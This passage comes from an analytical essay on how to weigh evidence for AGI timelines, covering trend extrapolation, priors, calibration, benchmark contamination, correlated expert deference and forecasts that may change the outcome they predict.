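Evidence can still be ranked for a particular target, even if no single ranking suits every purpose. For forecasting an automated coder, METR's time horizons are more relevant than estimates of world output in 5000 BCE. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about decisions. They think safety measures should respond to what AI systems can do, because a dangerous ability can matter before many people use the system, but that labor policy can wait for measured effects on jobs and productivity. A security agency and a labor ministry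 could therefore both be right to rank the same evidence differently.

People who work with the same kind of evidence also disagree. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. A forecaster who ranked expert opinion first would still have to choose between these estimates.

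### No result to calibrate against

AGI hasn't arrived, so researchers can't weight forecasting methods by past accuracy, as weather forecasters can with their models because they find out every day whether it rained. Even AGI's arrival would give only limited evidence about which method is better. Suppose a forecaster gives two methods equal weight, and one gave a 10% chance to the year when AGI actually arrives while the other gave 4%. The forecaster should then change the weights to 71% and 29%. The less accurate method would still be well worth considering, and there would be no second arrival to test them on.

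Until AGI arrives, each year without it provides some evidence about which methods forecast better. Suppose one method gave a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2025 and another gave 2%. They then gave chances of 70% and 98% to the actual outcome, which was no AGI by that date. If the two methods started with equal weights, their updated weights are 42% and 58%. This evidence counts against very early forecasts, but it barely separates two methods that both expect AGI after 2035.

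Short-range forecasts can be checked against outcomes, and AI experts have recently done somewhat better on them than superforecasters. But Sarma and colleagues warn that someone can be well calibrated on precise, short-term questions and poorly calibrated on vague, distant ones. They see no empirical basis for deciding whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting matters more when predicting AGI. In one tournament, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion, and the result doesn't show which group was wrong.

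Researchers disagree about how accurate past technology forecasts have been. Karnofsky thought futurists had done fine, based partly on an analysis of predictions by three science fiction writers. According to Maas, Dan Luu reviewed many other futurists, found that many had poor records, and argued that Karnofsky's own methods resembled theirs. Maas also suspects that people remember failed predictions better than successful ones. The public may debate a technology for decades if it keeps failing to appear, but there is much less debate beforehand if it arrives on time or unexpectedly. If he is right, the history of AI hype makes past forecasters look worse than they were.

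### Wrong models and uninformed priors

Detailed models and broad priors fail in different ways. Cotra's model uses many facts about computing and the brain, so it could be badly wrong if AGI depends mainly on something else. Davidson's prior largely avoids that risk, but only by leaving out how close AI already is to AGI.

How much a forecaster should rely on each depends on how likely the model's basic structure is to be right. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance of AGI by 2035 and a prior gives 5%. If she is 60% sure of the model's structure and would otherwise fall back on the prior, her forecast is

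0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 5% = 44%

If she is only 20% sure, it is 18%. She can't use the model or the prior to decide how sure she should be. Jennifer Lin raised a related problem in her review of Cotra's report. People start with different beliefs about how much of the brain's computation matters for intelligence, and the model's calculations may do little to change those beliefs.

One clear advantage of models is that they make intermediate predictions that can be tested. Effective compute grew much faster than Cotra expected, so other people could correct her model. A prior that gives AGI a 4% chance over 16 years is almost impossible to prove wrong. The risk that a model's structure is wrong is a reason to test the model and keep its distribution wide, but that risk doesn't make an untested prior equally good.

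A deeper difficulty is that people disagree about what AI still lacks. Sarma and colleagues consider this the central dispute in AGI forecasting. Some researchers think that existing methods will reach AGI with more computing power, more data and modest improvements. If they are right, compute projections and benchmark trends track progress toward AGI. Others think AGI needs new ideas. In that case, those trends could continue for years without producing AGI, and the time other research fields took to succeed may be a better guide. So forecasters would have to settle much of the timeline question before they could agree on how to rank the evidence.

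Sarma and colleagues suggest that AI forecasting may be *pre-paradigmatic*, an idea from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn that describes a field whose members don't yet agree on what counts as evidence. This is the best reason for not having a general ranking, because it explains why well-informed people weight the evidence differently even when they agree on what they are forecasting. More data alone might not end the dispute in such a field, but some results would still help. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether models from training runs of $10 billion or more can handle new kinds of problems as well as score higher on familiar ones.

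### Near and distant dates

The most useful line of evidence may also depend on how far away the date is. A trend is a good guide only while its causes last. Suppose there is a fixed chance each year that something breaks the trend, such as a shortage of money or chips. The chance that it survives falls with time:

| Years ahead | Trend intact, 5% chance of a break each year | Trend intact, 15% chance of a break each year |
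|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 72% |
| 5 | 77% | 44% |
| 10 | 60% | 20% |
| 20 | 36% | 4% |

A forecaster could weight the trend by the probability that it still holds and put the remaining weight on a broad prior. The trend would then get more than half the weight for about four years if the yearly risk of a break is 15%, and for about 13 years if it is 5%. Nobody knows the true risk, but METR's trend has gone about seven years without slowing, and from that Laplace's rule gives an 11% chance of a break in the next year.

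This is some reason to rank measured trends first when forecasting for 2028 and a prior first when forecasting for 2050. It is therefore a reason not to use one ranking for every date, but the forecaster would still rank the evidence for each date.

### Why some kind of ranking is unavoidable

A forecaster who combines several lines of evidence into one probability is weighting them, even if she doesn't state the weights. Suppose one line gives a 5% chance of AGI by 2035, another gives 60%, and she settles on 40%. If she took a weighted average, she gave the second line a weight of about 64%. Other people can dispute that weight if she publishes it, but not if she says only that she considered everything.

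Equal weights aren't neutral either, because the result depends on how finely someone happened to divide the list. Maas's list comes to about nine lines of evidence, with four in the outside-view group, three based on judgment and two in the inside-view group. Giving each line the same weight puts 44% on the outside view and 22% on the inside view. Counting biological anchors and the direct approach as two lines instead of one would raise the inside view's share to 30% without any new evidence. If each group gets the same weight instead, the outside and inside views get a third each.

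Some forecasters are open about how they rank the lines of evidence. In a comment on Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, one reader gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The reader didn't think deferring to other experts would make this forecast much later. Someone who trusts surveys or superforecasters more can see where they disagree with this reader.

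Sarma and colleagues also rate the evidence but sort it differently from Maas. They give high ratings to trends in computing power, capital investment and the general shift of forecasts toward earlier dates. Scaling laws get a medium rating, and specific dates and forecasts of economic effects get low ones. The ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date.

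None of the highly rated signals gives a date for AGI. For example, researchers can estimate fairly well how fast training compute is growing, but to turn that growth into a year they must also assume how much compute AGI requires, which is much less certain. A ranking by reliability could therefore differ greatly from a ranking by relevance.

### Do measured trends outweigh priors?

Some people argue that measurements of AI systems should now count for more than general priors. Time horizons depend on fewer doubtful assumptions than comparisons with the brain, and they describe AI itself instead of the average research field. Measurements can also correct false impressions of how much AI helps. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers were 19% slower when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Newer tools seem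 to help more.

Measurements become less trustworthy once companies try to improve them, a principle known as *Goodhart's law*. When researchers hid some of the answer options in a well-known multiple-choice benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 guessed them correctly 57% of the time, which raised the suspicion that it had seen the test during training. OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of one of its models to a public leaderboard, and it differed substantially from the version Meta released.

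Forecasters also need to explain a trend before they extend it far. For example, the AI Futures Project's extrapolation of AI revenue reaches about the size of today's world economy at the end of 2031. Either growth will slow well before then, or AI will transform the economy. The revenue figures alone don't show which is more likely, so a forecaster who uses them as evidence for AGI needs a separate reason to expect the growth to continue.

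The case for ranking measured trends first is good for narrow milestones in the next few years. Extending these trends has recently worked better than expecting a slowdown, and a prior that leaves out everything AI systems have done since 2020 adds little to a forecast for 2028. The case is weaker for AGI, because the forecaster must also judge how well success on tasks that a program can score predicts success on the rest of human work, which no existing trend line measures.

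### What agreement between methods adds

Even without a ranking, a forecaster might become more confident if separate lines of evidence agreed. In their April 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues find that expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved toward earlier dates. They argue that the shift is stronger evidence because it is consistent across independent methods, but add that all the methods have significant limitations.

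Language models drafted most of the review, so its details need checking. The researchers say that early drafts contained wrong years, misattributed quotes and papers that didn't exist, and that they checked every reference before publication. They saw no sign that the models' errors pushed the analysis in one direction. At least three problems remain:

- The review defines the high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in Grace's survey by Müller and Bostrom's easier standard instead of the survey's own. The mistake makes the 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation look less strange than it is.
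- The review repeats Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts, ten years after Grace pointed out the error in it.
- In one place the review puts Metaculus forecasts about five years after 2025, but in another it gives a median of about 2033.

None of this changes the direction of the shift, which is just as clear in AI Impacts' own figures.

The word "independent" is harder to defend, because the people who answer surveys, trade on prediction markets and update compute models all saw ChatGPT appear and later watched AI systems improve quickly. If they all moved their forecast dates in response, they drew the same conclusion from largely the same events. Their agreement makes it less likely that any one group misread those events, but it isn't three separate pieces of evidence that AGI is near. The review also mentions an "independent" European assessment that puts AGI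 between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, but RAND published both, and both drew on the same evidence.

Some of the outside-view evidence has shifted toward later dates. Newer economic data made Roodman's date later, and each year without AGI lowers Davidson's probability for 2036. Sarma and colleagues leave both out of their comparison. The methods that shifted toward earlier dates mostly respond to recent progress in AI, while Roodman's and Davidson's use almost no information about it. We would expect this pattern if a single cause, the speed of recent progress, explained most of the shift toward earlier dates.

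Individual forecasts have also moved later at times. Sarma and colleagues note that in late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030, and that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described AGI as a decade away. Metaculus's median forecast for general AI also moved later during 2025. Sarma and colleagues see such changes as a healthy response to evidence, and note that 2030 is still far earlier than the dates of 2050 or later that were common five years before. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast earlier again. These reversals are a reason to distrust small changes, but they don't undo the longer shift toward earlier dates.

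That shift also isn't a reason to expect the dates to keep moving. If a forecaster expects next year's evidence, on average, to raise her probability of AGI by 2035, she should raise it now. Several years of revisions in the same direction may mean that forecasters reacted too slowly, or that AI progress surprised them several times in a row.

Agreement on which way forecasts are moving is also much weaker than agreement on a date. In the surveys, the expected date for full automation moved 66 years earlier between 2022 and 2024, but it is still more than half a century after the expected date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

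### Deference to the same few people

Forecasters can also agree simply because they trust the same people, as in the deference cycles that Maas warns about. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few people who state a timeline have worked it out for themselves. They may treat one another's views as separate evidence when most of what they know comes from the same ten or so people. This is likely to make everyone overconfident.

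A simple formula shows how much this can matter. If the errors of any two forecasts have a correlation of ρ, then n equally good forecasts are worth about as much as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.7, ten forecasts are worth 1.4 independent ones, and a thousand are still worth only 1.4. Asking more people in the same circle therefore adds almost nothing, while one forecaster who reached her date by a different route could add a lot.

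Clarke (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, asked users of two forums to rank the three people they deferred to most. The 91 respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra. The answers varied more than Clarke had expected, which counts somewhat against the idea that everyone follows the same ten people. But anyone could take part, and people with views of their own may have been keener to answer. It is also unclear whether someone who has read Cotra's report and changed a few inputs has formed an independent view.

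Forecasting is a small field, so the same people appear in several lines of evidence. Epoch's review included both Cotra's model and her personal forecast. She now works at METR, whose estimate of progress at Anthropic changed the AI Futures Project's dates. Sarma and colleagues thank Cotra and Kokotajlo for feedback on their review, but also Arvind Narayanan, a well-known skeptic of rapid change.

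Deferring to someone who knows more is often sensible, but it is a mistake to count the borrowed opinion as new evidence. People can avoid this by saying where their view came from. Clarke's 2022 post includes the example of someone who spent 30 minutes putting their own numbers into the biological anchors model, got a median of 2030 and isn't sure they accept all its assumptions. Another person trusts Cotra because she seems to have thought about the question most. A reader who knows this can count both answers mainly as evidence of what Cotra's work implies.

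### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of when AGI will arrive can affect the outcome. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The American semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for its planning, and companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up.

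Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon can attract money and researchers, which may bring AGI closer. They also make investment weaker as separate evidence, because the companies that spend the most on AI often publish the earliest dates, and those dates help persuade investors to fund that spending. If forecast dates get earlier as budgets grow, one may be causing the other.

The effect on the date is probably modest unless the extra spending lasts. If effective compute is already growing 15-fold a year, doubling the budget for the largest training run brings any given compute threshold forward by about three months (ln(2)/ln(15) years). A tenfold increase brings it forward by about ten months. To move the date by many years, forecasts would have to change the growth rate of spending for a long time.

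Forecasts can also delay AGI. If an early forecast alarms a government into restricting AI development, AGI may arrive later than predicted, even if the forecast would otherwise have been right. The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that no government slows development. If one did, a late arrival wouldn't show that the project's dates were wrong, and forecasters would lose one of their few chances to learn which methods deserved the most weight.
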